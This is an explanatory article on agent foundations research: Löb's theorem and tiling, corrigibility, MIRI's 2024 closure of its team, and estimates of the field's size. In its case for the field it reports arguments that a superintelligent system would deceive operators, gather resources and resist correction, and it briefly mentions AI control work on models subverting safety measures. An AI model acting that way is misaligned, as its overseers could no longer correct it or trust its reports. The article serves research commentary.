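# Why agent foundations research shrank while senior researchers called for more theory

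## What is agent foundations research, and why was it thought necessary?

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research that tries to work out, mostly with mathematics and philosophy, what it means for something to be an agent. An agent is anything, whether a person or a program, that chooses its actions to bring about some outcome. Researchers study what it means for an agent to have goals and beliefs, make decisions, change itself, and trust another agent. They want answers that hold for agents of any design or ability, because the agents that worry them most do not exist yet. Those agents are superintelligences, meaning AI systems far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work. The researchers want to solve alignment, the problem of how to build such a system so that it does what people want.

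The name "agent foundations" comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that was the field's main home until it closed its agent foundations team in 2024. The founding document is MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, which consists of an overview paper by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein (2014) and six supporting papers. Nobody knew how a superintelligent system would work internally, so MIRI proposed to work on the basic concepts and theory that engineers would probably need for any design.

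Agent foundations is one part of alignment theory, which covers mathematical and conceptual work on alignment. Proving theorems about debate, a proposed method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, is alignment theory but not agent foundations, because the theorems concern one procedure rather than agency in general. Prosaic alignment tries to align AI built with known machine-learning methods, without first needing a new theory of intelligence. In iterated amplification, for example, a person answers hard questions with the help of copies of a model, and developers then train the model to imitate the combined answers. Empirical alignment research, which overlaps heavily with prosaic work, consists of experiments on existing AI models, such as examining a trained neural network to find which internal parts produce some behaviour.

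Some of these other approaches have an equally ambitious target. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) includes a map of AI safety that groups agent foundations, under its older name "highly reliable agent designs", with iterated amplification and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside models) as work that attempts to scale to superintelligence. The disagreement is over whether anyone has to understand agency in general before such work can succeed.

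### The main problems

Embedded agency is the broadest of the problems. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) starts by observing that textbook models treat a rational agent like someone playing a video game, who sits outside the game, affects it only through a controller, and can in principle hold the whole game in mind. A real agent is part of the world it acts on. It is smaller than that world, so it cannot contain a full model of it, and its parts can be altered like any other object. The best-known theoretical ideal, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, fails here because it considers every computable environment but is itself uncomputable, so it cannot appear in any of the environments it considers.

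Demski and Garrabrant treat most of the field's other problems as aspects of this one. In decision theory, the problem is defining "the best available action" for a program that will in fact output only one action. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a program playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Standard causal reasoning recommends betraying the copy, even though the copy will necessarily do whatever the program does.

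Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. For example, a person can know exactly how a Rube Goldberg machine is built and still not know which of two chutes the ball will come out of. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty because it assumes that reasoners know every consequence of their beliefs.

A corrigible AI lets its makers correct it. The shutdown problem, a toy version of corrigibility, is to find preferences that lead an agent to shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to cause or prevent the press. Soares and Fallenstein thought that merely penalising deception would fail, because an agent with a motive to resist would look for manipulations that the definition of deception didn't cover.

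Tiling, the last of the main problems, is about self-modification. Researchers say a property of an agent "tiles" if the agent would not choose to drop it when rewriting itself or building a successor, so the property repeats from one generation to the next like a pattern on a tiled floor.

### A worked example: tiling and Löb's theorem

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Marcello Herreshoff gave the first formal treatment of the tiling problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). They set out to describe agents that will approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves. The most natural way to define such an agent formally conflicts with a theorem of logic.

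Suppose an agent takes an action only after it finds a proof that the action is safe, where "safe" can stand for any property its makers care about. The proof must be in a formal theory T, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference such as those of arithmetic. The agent then gets the chance to build a successor that thinks faster and finds longer proofs, but follows the same rule and uses the same T. Should the agent build it?

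If an agent could predict everything its successor will ever do, the successor would be no smarter than the agent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. It means that the agent can't check a smarter successor's actions one by one and has to approve the successor on general grounds. The agent knows that the successor will take an action only if T proves the action safe. To conclude that the action is safe, the agent needs the principle "if T proves a statement, the statement is true", and since it acts only on proofs in T, it needs T to prove that principle.

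Write $\Box P$ for "there is a proof of P in T". The parent then needs T to prove $\Box P \to P$ for every P of the form "this action is safe". A human onlooker who trusts T's axioms would grant this without a second thought. T cannot, and the reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955:

$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

In words, T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only when T already proves P.

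The proof is short given Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency. If T proves $\Box P \to P$, then T with "not P" added as an axiom can prove that T does not prove P. But "T does not prove P" is equivalent to "T and 'not P' are consistent together", so the enlarged theory has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must therefore be inconsistent. This means "not P" contradicts T, so T proves P.

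The parent can confirm that a successor's action is safe only if it has already proved this itself, which means doing the successor's thinking in advance. It also can't use a theory that includes the general principle that whatever the theory proves is true. Such a theory would prove $\Box P \to P$ when P is "0 = 1", so by Löb's theorem it would prove that 0 = 1.

A parent agent can approve a successor that acts on proofs in a theory T if the parent reasons in a stronger theory, T plus the axiom "whatever T proves is true". The successor has only T, so it can approve only a grandchild that uses a still weaker theory. The agent's reasoning therefore gets weaker with each generation, even though it rewrites itself in order to reason better. An agent that starts three levels above the weakest theory reaches that theory after three generations. Researchers call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

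Letting agents trust their future selves without justification does not help much. Demski and Garrabrant describe such agents, which tend to be consistent but can put a task off forever because they are always confident that a later self will do it.

Löb's theorem also causes trouble in decision theory, in a puzzle that Demski and Garrabrant work through. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. Let P be "if I take the five I get five dollars, and if I take the ten I get nothing". If the agent finds a proof of P, it will take the five. The first half of P is then true, and so is the second, since in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of P would make P true. The agent's theory can prove this, and by Löb's theorem it can then prove P itself. Given enough time to search, the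 agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Abram Demski, who spent years on this problem at MIRI, states it broadly enough to cover today's leading AI models, which are built by machine learning and do not act only on formal proofs. Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, describes it as the question of when one intelligence can trust another. He explains in a reply to a reader that the hard part is trusting something at least as intelligent as oneself, rather than copying. One cannot predict such a system's behaviour in detail, so the trust has to rest on general principles, such as an understanding of its goals. When the parent is a human and the successor is an AI, this is the alignment problem.

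It took some time to work out how far the logical obstacle applies to more realistic agents. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein reported that partial solutions existed in toy models, and that many of the same obstacles reappeared in early attempts to combine logic with probability. Four years later, Soares announced that he had solved the original problem and that a paper would follow at some point. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) takes up Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents who reason in probabilities, and sketches simple tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility.

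One of these theorems concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy (what to do in every possible situation) in a single calculation. If payoffs depend only on outward behaviour, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because for every policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same behaviour without it. The researchers did not find this very satisfying, because an agent that decides everything at once never has to trust a later self, and that trust was what they wanted to understand. Their theorem for an agent that decides one situation at a time needs what they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption", namely that the agent believes its own decisions are good. So the specific obstacle of 2013 looks avoidable, at least for agents that do not require proof, but the underlying question about trust is still open. The researchers also say that tiling theorems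 are a long way from yielding practical advice.

### The case for the field

The argument for agent foundations research starts from the limits of testing. Soares and Fallenstein cite a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell, in which a genetic algorithm was supposed to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Instead, it turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation that contained only the features the designers thought relevant would never have produced that solution. Designers can try again after a failed oscillator, but they might not get a second attempt with a superintelligent system. Soares and Fallenstein argue that such a system would by default have reasons to gather resources, deceive its operators and resist correction, because those things help with almost any goal. They therefore want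 a formal account of why the system should be expected to keep behaving well, rather than just extensive testing and a gut feeling that it will.

This premise rules out only learning by trial and error on superintelligence itself. Whether experiments on weaker systems are useful is a separate question that is still disputed.

The next premise is that nobody can yet say properly what an aligned system would be. MIRI calls the remedy deconfusion, research that produces clearer concepts and questions rather than techniques or measurements. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, describes it as reaching the point where one can think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. At ten, he was puzzled that eight plus infinity is still infinity, and wondered what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians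 of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty he no longer was, even though he was not a better mathematician than they were, because later mathematicians had developed coherent concepts that he could learn.

Soares thought that "optimization" and "aiming", the words needed to talk about pointing an AI at a goal, were still in their pre-1700 state. Some dangers seem to arise only once a system reasons about the real world, which the chess computer Deep Blue did not do. Such reasoning can't require a literal physical description of reality, because ancient humans reasoned about the world well without one. Soares admitted that he could not state the distinction precisely.

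The Alignment Forum's overview page *agent foundations* gives a second illustration. Suppose you want an AI to make as much diamond as possible, and you define diamond in terms of atoms as classical physics describes them. If the AI then learns quantum mechanics, its new model of the world need not contain anything that matches your definition, and it may end up with no goal at all. If we can't reliably specify a goal this simple, we are much further from specifying "act in humanity's interest".

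The last step in the argument is that the concepts have to be worked out before the machines are built. Soares and Fallenstein argue for this by analogy with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe reasoned that no mere mechanism could play chess, since no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible continuations. Nobody could build that player, but the description gave later programmers an ideal to approximate with shortcuts, and a reason to expect the shortcuts to work. Soares and Fallenstein concede that in many technologies application came before theory, but they hold that this order is unacceptable where mistakes can put lives at risk.

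Soares also argued that AI developers might not discover the theory in the course of building human-level systems. Evolution produced human intelligence without any theory of intelligence, and humans then invented birth control, which works against the reproduction that evolution selected for. Developers might likewise reach human-level AI by brute search and find that the system's goals only loosely match the ones they trained it for. Soares and Fallenstein also didn't think people could leave this work to the AI, since a system with a motive to deceive its makers couldn't be trusted to tell them how to remove that motive.

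The case for the research depends mostly on this final step, and the field's supporters have not all meant the same thing by it. Rice and Manheim separated four arguments. The mildest is that the research is of some incidental use to safety. The second is deconfusion, described above. The third is that researchers can find a theory exact enough to build at least one safe AI from the ground up. The most ambitious is that they can find a theory that predicts how *any* AI will behave, including an opaque one that somebody else trained. Rice and Manheim found that proponents had sometimes used more than one of these arguments or left unclear which one they were making. The difference between the last two matters in practice because a theory for building one safe system is of little help if everyone builds AI with ordinary machine learning instead.

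### Neither quite mathematics nor quite science

Alex Altair, whose research group Dovetail works on agent foundations, wants to understand a real phenomenon, agents, by almost entirely mathematical methods. He thinks this is possible because agency does not depend on what the agent is made of, but he does not yet know which mathematical object is the right one to study. *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (Altair, 2025) distinguishes this work from science, which looks for theories that predict further observations, and from mathematics, which derives theorems from axioms that need not describe anything real. Outsiders often ask what experiments the field plans to run, and Altair finds the question awkward because his work does not follow the scientific pattern.

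He spends his working days reading mathematics books, pacing, and trying to formulate and prove theorems. He cannot experiment on powerful agents because none exist, and he considers them too dangerous to create for that purpose. He thinks existing AI models do not display what he is trying to understand, though he considers it appropriate for other safety researchers to study them. He believes he already has the information he needs but does not understand it.

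Altair's favourite comparison is with the theory of computation, much of which people worked out before they had computers. He presents Alan Turing's 1936 paper as an effort to understand computation so that people could build better machines. As a reader pointed out, Turing wrote it to settle a question in pure mathematics, David Hilbert's decision problem. The comparison still partly holds because Turing's definition turned out to be what engineers needed, but Turing did not set out to do what Altair is doing.

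It also assumes that agency, like computation, has a compact definition that can be found. One sympathetic commenter wondered whether agents might be more like the complex systems biologists study, where some theorems are available but much of the behaviour has to be observed or simulated. Others argued more harshly that researchers can't discover their mistakes without experiments. Altair replied that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality, and that he will look for ways to apply a theory once he has one that makes strong claims. After a little over three years he did not have such a theory, and he would not be surprised to need a few more years.

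Supporters call the field pre-paradigmatic, meaning it has no agreed problems, methods or standards of progress. According to Dovetail's wiki page *Deconfusion*, the field's researchers have strong intuitions that certain formal objects should be definable and have certain provable properties, but they have not yet defined them.

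## What happened to agent foundations at MIRI?

MIRI has changed its purpose several times, and agent foundations was its main focus for only about four years. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the organisation in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment. According to its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities concerned with existential risk and better reasoning, and turned to agent foundations in 2013. An engineering programme became the main focus in 2017. The agent foundations team continued alongside that programme and, after it ended, kept working until June 2024.

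### The turn to mathematics

Until early 2013, MIRI was called the Singularity Institute and also ran rationality training and the Singularity Summit, a yearly public conference. It handed both to other organisations. In *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*, MIRI (2013) then announced that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of "Friendly AI", its term at the time for a self-improving AI that stably keeps humane values.

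MIRI doubted that more outreach would achieve much. Research centres at Oxford and Cambridge had also begun to do it, and MIRI couldn't match their prestige. MIRI thought it had the advantage in mathematics, since Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop the technical side of the subject. It also expected mathematicians to take up a clearly stated problem whether or not they shared its worries about AI. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it on its blog. Good work on strategy or philosophy was harder to buy, partly because few people knew the subject well enough.

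In November 2012, a four-person workshop produced a new probabilistic logic, which offered a way around Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently rich formal language can't define truth for its own sentences. MIRI planned more workshops, which were cheap at about $5,000 each, while Yudkowsky wrote up open problems, starting with the Löbian obstacle. MIRI hoped that the philosophical problems would eventually become mathematical ones too.

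One of MIRI's leaders gave two further reasons that autumn in Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*: somebody had to start making technical progress because nobody else would, and certain strategic insights would probably come only from doing the research. By the following summer MIRI was more confident that it was on the right path, and in *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) it promised to cut outreach further and invest more in the technical agenda, which Soares and Fallenstein set out later that year.

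The best-known result of this period is probably logical induction, a procedure for assigning probabilities to logical statements and improving them over time. MIRI's *Technical Governance* page still lists it among its past alignment papers. Each probability is treated as the price of a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true, so a probability of 50% means that anyone can buy or sell the share for 50 cents. Roughly, the probabilities count as good if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. Another paper on the list proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and uses it to show that programs with limited resources can cooperate robustly in games where betrayal is the rational choice under standard theory.

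### The 2017 push and what "largely failed"

MIRI (2017) wrote in its fundraising post that it had talked since 2015 about running several research programmes at once. In its review of the year, MIRI called 2017 a big transitional year because the new projects relied much more on hands-on programming.

The new programme had a more practical aim than agent foundations. Today's AI models are trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside a network to reduce its errors, so developers end up with a system whose workings they did not design. Soares wanted foundations for a different kind of AI that would be practical to build and easier to align. MIRI did most of this work in private. It described the aims in general terms, as new low-level foundations for optimisation, transparent parts of cognition, and experiments on some specific alignment problems.

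At the end of 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the domain was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed, but he thought they were moving too slowly given how soon he expected human-level AI. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and some turned to different experiments.

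It would be easy to read this as a verdict on agent foundations, but Soares was writing about the 2017 push. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) likewise tied the cutback to the research directions that MIRI had described in 2018. In the strategy post, MIRI treated agent foundations work separately, among the programmes it had been running in parallel, and picked two pieces of theory as its most interesting public work of the year:

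- Scott Garrabrant's *Cartesian frames* drops the usual assumption that an agent and its environment are separate things with a fixed channel between them. The boundary instead depends on how one chooses to divide up a situation, which is one way into the problem of embedded agency.
- Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's *infra-Bayesianism* is a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one is considering. An agent smaller than its world is always at risk of this.

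Demski was also fairly upbeat. He thought recent agent foundations research had gone through an important shift in perspective, and he called one of his own arguments against causal decision theory a "large-ish" result.

The failure probably still hurt the team. Soares and Yudkowsky had set it up, and they ended 2020 with no research plan they believed in and a low opinion of most of the alternatives. At the time, MIRI considered becoming a home for diverse approaches to alignment. That would have suited the agent foundations researchers well, but MIRI went in almost the opposite direction.

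### From research to policy

For the next two years MIRI looked for a better plan. It continued its modest support for agent foundations, but the team stayed the same size and MIRI did not try to expand it. MIRI also helped set up a shared office for other AI safety groups, including Redwood Research, and often encouraged researchers and engineers who did not obviously fit MIRI's own unusual research to apply to Redwood.

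MIRI's leaders meanwhile became more openly pessimistic. Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that he saw no way out "through hard work alone". On 1 April 2022, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). The post was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but it opened with the claim that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve alignment.

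In January 2024, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, described a change of strategy. MIRI's top priority was now an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Communications came second, largely to support the policy work, and research would probably rank below both. If governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them to at least build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous projects later.

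This was partly because AI had advanced faster than some at MIRI expected. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind early versions of ChatGPT, made it more plausible to them that dangerous AI needed few or no further algorithmic advances. In autumn 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match humans across intellectual work) would arrive. Their median answer was nine years and the mean was 14.6, with one outlier at 52.

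Nine years may be long enough for a programme of theory, so the deadline alone does not explain the decision. MIRI's leaders also thought that alignment research, including their own, was moving much too slowly, and that most of the field was working on side issues or assuming the main difficulties away.

The other development was good news about public opinion. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the most-read page on the magazine's website for a week. The heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At a US Senate forum Bourgon attended, the majority leader began by asking everyone for their probability of an AI doomsday. Bourgon still thought the policy efforts in MIRI's new strategy were very unlikely to save humanity, but he thought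 every other plan MIRI knew of was even less likely to.

Soares and Yudkowsky had a further reason, which appears in a footnote. Both believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at all at its current level of cognitive ability. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first, for example by "uploading" (running a human mind on a computer), and then have the smarter humans work out alignment. A long halt would make agent foundations worth funding again if time were the only problem, but it wouldn't help today's researchers much if humans aren't currently capable of solving alignment.

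MIRI published a dissent by Lisa Thiergart, its research manager, in the same set of footnotes. She agreed that a push on communications and policy could help in the short term, but thought research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage over the medium to long term. MIRI had made almost the same argument in 2013 to justify shifting towards research.

Thiergart wanted MIRI to change its research by adding empirical staff and doing more technical work in support of regulation, such as safety standards. She suggested that MIRI use its agent foundations experience to produce theoretical frameworks for this purpose. She expected technical arguments aimed at government advisers and AI companies to do more good than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. She was less hopeful than her colleagues about getting substantial regulation within one to three years.

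In the April newsletter, Harlan Stewart of MIRI's communications team wrote that MIRI was continuing to support various technical research programmes. He also announced a new technical AI governance team to study the technical side of regulation and treaties. The team consisted of Thiergart and Peter Barnett, and MIRI hoped to expand it to five to eight people by the end of the year. So MIRI was hiring researchers two months before it closed the agent foundations team, and it had about two years of spending in reserve.

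### The closure

MIRI announced the closure of its agent foundations team in its June 2024 newsletter. Garrabrant and the rest of the team would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. MIRI said that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally "sponsored" the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results from this kind of work in the time available, because AI capabilities were progressing so quickly. It praised the team's "stellar work" and did not suggest that the research was mistaken.

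Senior leaders had considered keeping the team in some form. One option was to change its focus. MIRI did not say what the new focus would have been, but Thiergart's suggestion of theory in support of safety standards would have been one candidate. The second option was to make the team independent through fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity receives and administers money for a group that has no legal entity of its own. The team's funding would have been restricted to its own work, on a model similar to that of the research group AI Impacts. MIRI rejected both options, and its only public explanation was that parting ways "made the most sense".

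MIRI's stated reasons explain why its leaders no longer wanted to spend their own time and money on the team, but they do not really explain why it rejected fiscal sponsorship, under which other people could have paid for the research.

Readers of the newsletter offered some possible explanations for the closure. One at first thought it was a really bad move and drafted an open letter against it, arguing that this research might be critical and should be ready in case AI systems became able to help with it. After talking to the team, this reader decided not to publish it, concluding that the researchers would be better off in their own institution, where they could raise money and set their agenda freely, "rather than being crammed into an org which was not hopeful about their work". Another reader thought that separation would leave MIRI freer to take controversial political positions and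 let the researchers approach funders who disagreed with those positions. These arguments are sensible, but they come from outsiders, and MIRI may have had other reasons.

Demski's account is blunter than the newsletter's. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, which he wrote a little over a month after losing his job, he says MIRI "eliminated" the team as part of its change of strategy. The decision process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and afterwards he had to apply for grants and look for work. He also felt somewhat burned out by highly secretive research and wanted to work more openly.

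Several people, including some at MIRI, told Demski that he should carry on with roughly the same work. So some people at MIRI still thought this research was a good use of his time, even though the organisation would no longer pay for it.

### What would a pause be for?

The closure also raised a problem for MIRI's new strategy. A halt to AI development is supposed to allow time to solve the alignment problem, but someone still has to do that work. In the comments on the newsletter, one reader asked why MIRI would not at least want to sponsor research on problems it thought humanity needed to solve. Anticipating the reply that smarter humans should do the work, the reader argued that even if the plan was to wait for genetically enhanced children to grow up, they would presumably benefit from as much earlier research as possible.

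Another commenter argued that the aim should be to maximise the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of alignment insights, so even a long delay achieves nothing if nobody does useful research during it. The commenter thought that putting everything into a pause made sense only if the pause was close to complete and indefinite, and did not see how the world would get one.

A MIRI staff member replied that the organisation still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. They said MIRI was open to good projects of every kind, whether or not they were alignment work, and whether they would be valuable with a pause or without one. But its leaders "didn't have enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular" to keep supporting it. The staff member personally thought the field's existence was net-positive. When somebody asked which alignment projects might qualify,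 nobody from MIRI answered in the thread.

This reply answers the charge that MIRI saw no need for alignment research during a pause, but it doesn't explain why agent foundations was not a good candidate for that research. The field is slow, has long-standing open problems and needs little equipment, so it seems like the sort of work that would benefit from a few extra decades. Soares and Yudkowsky could answer that people of ordinary intelligence will not get far however long they have. In their formula, the rate of insights would then be very low now and much higher after human enhancement, and the sensible policy would be to make the delay as long as possible. But this argument depends on a halt that lasts for decades. If governments manage only a few years, only ordinary researchers will be available to do the work, and MIRI will have let go of some of the most experienced ones.

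### MIRI since the closure

One reader of the June newsletter asked for a postmortem on MIRI's agent foundations work. Another wanted one on the 2013 decision, and wondered how much influence MIRI might have had if it had kept the Singularity Summit. MIRI's later explanations are brief and cover alignment research as a whole. In an end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) wrote that this research, in-house and elsewhere, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". It said its own cutbacks began in late 2020 and 2021. By mid-2025, MIRI was describing alignment research as "a fairly small part" of its activities, and its research page listed the agent foundations papers under past work.

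The organisation has since grown in other directions. Soares and Yudkowsky published a book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in 2025. That December, MIRI hoped to hire two to eight more people for its communications team within three months.

In 2026 MIRI launched AI StopWatch, a daily news and commentary service. It also covers jobs, robots and privacy, because MIRI hopes that readers who come for those subjects will become more willing to listen to its views on extinction. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), the newsletter that introduced the service, also lists six new papers, all from the technical governance team. That team had earlier drafted a sample treaty for a global halt. Of the four governance scenarios it examined, it thought all except a halt carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

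These publications show no sign of a return to agent foundations. In November 2026, the latest posts on MIRI's blog included a memo on China's statements about AI governance and an offer of 1,000 free copies of the book.

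## How far has the field shrunk, and where did its researchers go?

MIRI was the largest employer in agent foundations, and when it closed its team, the field lost more than half of the jobs in the only available count. That count comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which estimates how many people work at AI safety organisations. McAleese found organisations using Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web, and then estimated each one's staff from its website. He counted in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time workers make one FTE. He also assigned each organisation a single category and recorded when it was founded and, if it had closed, when it closed.

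The agent foundations category contains four organisations: MIRI with 10 FTEs, Dovetail with 5, CORAL with 2 and Orthogonal with 1. Together they had 18 FTEs before MIRI's closure and 8 after it. Those 8 were about 1.3% of the 620 FTEs McAleese counted across technical AI safety in September 2025. He later corrected the total to 604, mainly by removing a double entry for one organisation, but this barely changes the percentage.

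Technical AI safety roughly doubled in three years, from McAleese's 2022 estimate of about 300 FTEs to 604 in 2025, while agent foundations shrank by more than half. The doubling may be exaggerated, because it compares two separate estimates. The organisations on the 2025 list that already existed in 2022 have 386 FTEs between them, and growth from 386 to 604 is only 56%. But that calculation tends to understate growth, because McAleese gave each organisation one headcount and applied it to every year since its founding, which overstates the past size of any group that has grown.

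This shortcut also affects the agent foundations figures. Dovetail counts as 5 FTEs from 2022 onwards, but Alex Altair, who runs it, estimated an average of 2 for 2024 in a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), one of a series of annual surveys. His number would give the field 15 FTEs before the closure rather than 18. MIRI's figure of 10 is also doubtful. It covers every year until the closure, including those when MIRI worked mainly on its engineering programme, and some of the ten may not have worked on agent foundations.

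A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley objected that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that present themselves as AI safety organisations. Many people work on safety at universities and companies without that label, and the list also left out many Chinese groups. It gave the researcher's own centre 10 FTEs, when the true figure was about 18. McAleese accepted the point about what he had measured. Omissions like these matter most for small categories. If the count missed four independent researchers in agent foundations, the field would be 50% larger than he estimated.

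### How much depends on the definition

Some other research areas are close to agent foundations, and McAleese had to put each organisation in one category. He listed the Alignment Research Center (ARC), with 4 FTEs, under theoretical AI safety research. ARC looks for formal explanations of what a neural network does, so that developers can predict when an unfamiliar input would lead to extreme behaviour. This is alignment theory but not agent foundations, because it concerns neural networks rather than agents in general. Someone who mainly cares about methods that could work for superintelligence might include it anyway.

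Four other groups are further away but do at least some theory:

- Timaeus applies singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how learning systems settle on solutions, to neural networks.
- ACS builds formal models of how agents combine into larger agents.
- Vincent Conitzer's research group studies game theory for AI systems.
- Softmax works on aligning many agents with one another.

The table below adds up McAleese's corrected figures under three definitions, with his single headcount for each organisation in every year it was active.

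| Organisations included | FTEs in 2021 | FTEs in 2023 | FTEs in 2025 | Share of technical FTEs in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations category only | 12 | 18 | 8 | 1.3% |
| The same, plus ARC | 16 | 22 | 12 | 2.0% |
| The same, plus ARC and the four other groups | 16 | 43 | 36 | 6.0% |

The field shrank between 2023 and 2025 under all three definitions, because newer groups did not make up for the loss of MIRI's ten posts. Under the narrowest definition it is smaller than it was in 2021, though it has more than doubled since then under the broadest.

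This helps explain a disagreement about whether the field has shrunk. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth argued that most alignment researchers had drifted towards easy problems. About a year later, a reader reviewing the essay complained that Wentworth made alignment sound dead "despite the field growing every year (including many agent foundations approaches)". The reviewer gave no figures for agent foundations. The claim that agent foundations is growing holds if it includes theory about learning and groups of agents, and if the comparison is with 2021. On a narrow definition, the claim may also hold for ideas, since researchers have started several new lines of work in the past few years, but it is wrong about paid posts at organisations devoted to agent foundations.

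### Other ways to count

The annual surveys list research programmes and the people behind them, so they can include independent researchers whom a list of organisations would miss. The series began with *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023), and the latest edition is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). The surveys are rough guides because Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry.

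The surveys' usable estimates don't show a collapse. Vanessa Kosoy's programme, which includes the infra-Bayesian theory that MIRI highlighted in 2020, had 2 FTEs in 2023 and 3 in both 2024 and 2025. Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the hypothesis that many different minds learn to use similar concepts, had about 2 in 2023 and between 1 and 10 after that. Orthogonal's main programme had about 3 in 2023 and between 1 and 10 in 2024, but it isn't listed among the theory programmes of 2025.

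Arb Research did not estimate FTEs for agent foundations itself, but it named eight people. Five were the members of Altair's group, Dovetail, listed in the 2024 edition. Two, Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat, came from MIRI. The eighth, Thane Ruthenis, was from neither Dovetail nor the old MIRI team.

The field is slightly larger than this suggests. Cole Wyeth wrote or co-wrote at least four of the ten outputs that Arb Research listed under agent foundations, but he is not among Arb's eight names or on McAleese's list. In one of these papers, he and Marcus Hutter work out formally how ideal agents like AIXI fail when they are embedded in the world.

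Arb Research also had separate entries for tiling, corrigibility, natural abstractions and Kosoy's programme. Its estimates for these add up to between 7 and 43 FTEs, with some people counted twice because they appear in more than one entry. That range is too wide to show whether the field has grown or shrunk. The length of the surveys doesn't show this either. They grew from about 200 links in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, but Arb Research's *Methodology* page attributes the increase partly to the growth of AI safety and partly to a more thorough search.

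Published papers are another possible measure. In a 2026 project, researchers had a language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that the three main machine-learning conferences had accepted since 2019. The model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety papers. It put 657 of these under interpretability and 27, or about 1.2% of the safety papers, under agent foundations.

That is close to agent foundations' 1.3% share of FTEs, but the match is probably a coincidence. Agent foundations researchers publish much of their work on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, or at their own small conferences. The language model also found only 9 papers on AI control, which studies how to get useful work out of AI models that might be trying to subvert safety measures. Redwood Research alone has 10 FTEs in that category on McAleese's list, so a subject can have many staff but few papers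 at these conferences. A total for the years since 2019 also can't show whether agent foundations has declined.

### A list of names

In June 2026, Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett, in *PSA* (2026), listed everyone they knew of who was working directly on how to align superintelligent AI. They had recently talked to someone who assumed that a large fraction of the AI safety community did this. Their list had four entries:

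- ARC.
- "Probably" Sequent, a new alignment theory organisation that has since changed its name to Resolution.
- Parts of Google DeepMind, for "agent foundations work" and some work on debate.
- Scattered people at universities or working independently.

In their view, most other safety researchers worked less directly, for example by testing models for dangerous capabilities, assessing risks or studying how misalignment arises. They did not call this a mistake, and neither of them worked on alignment.

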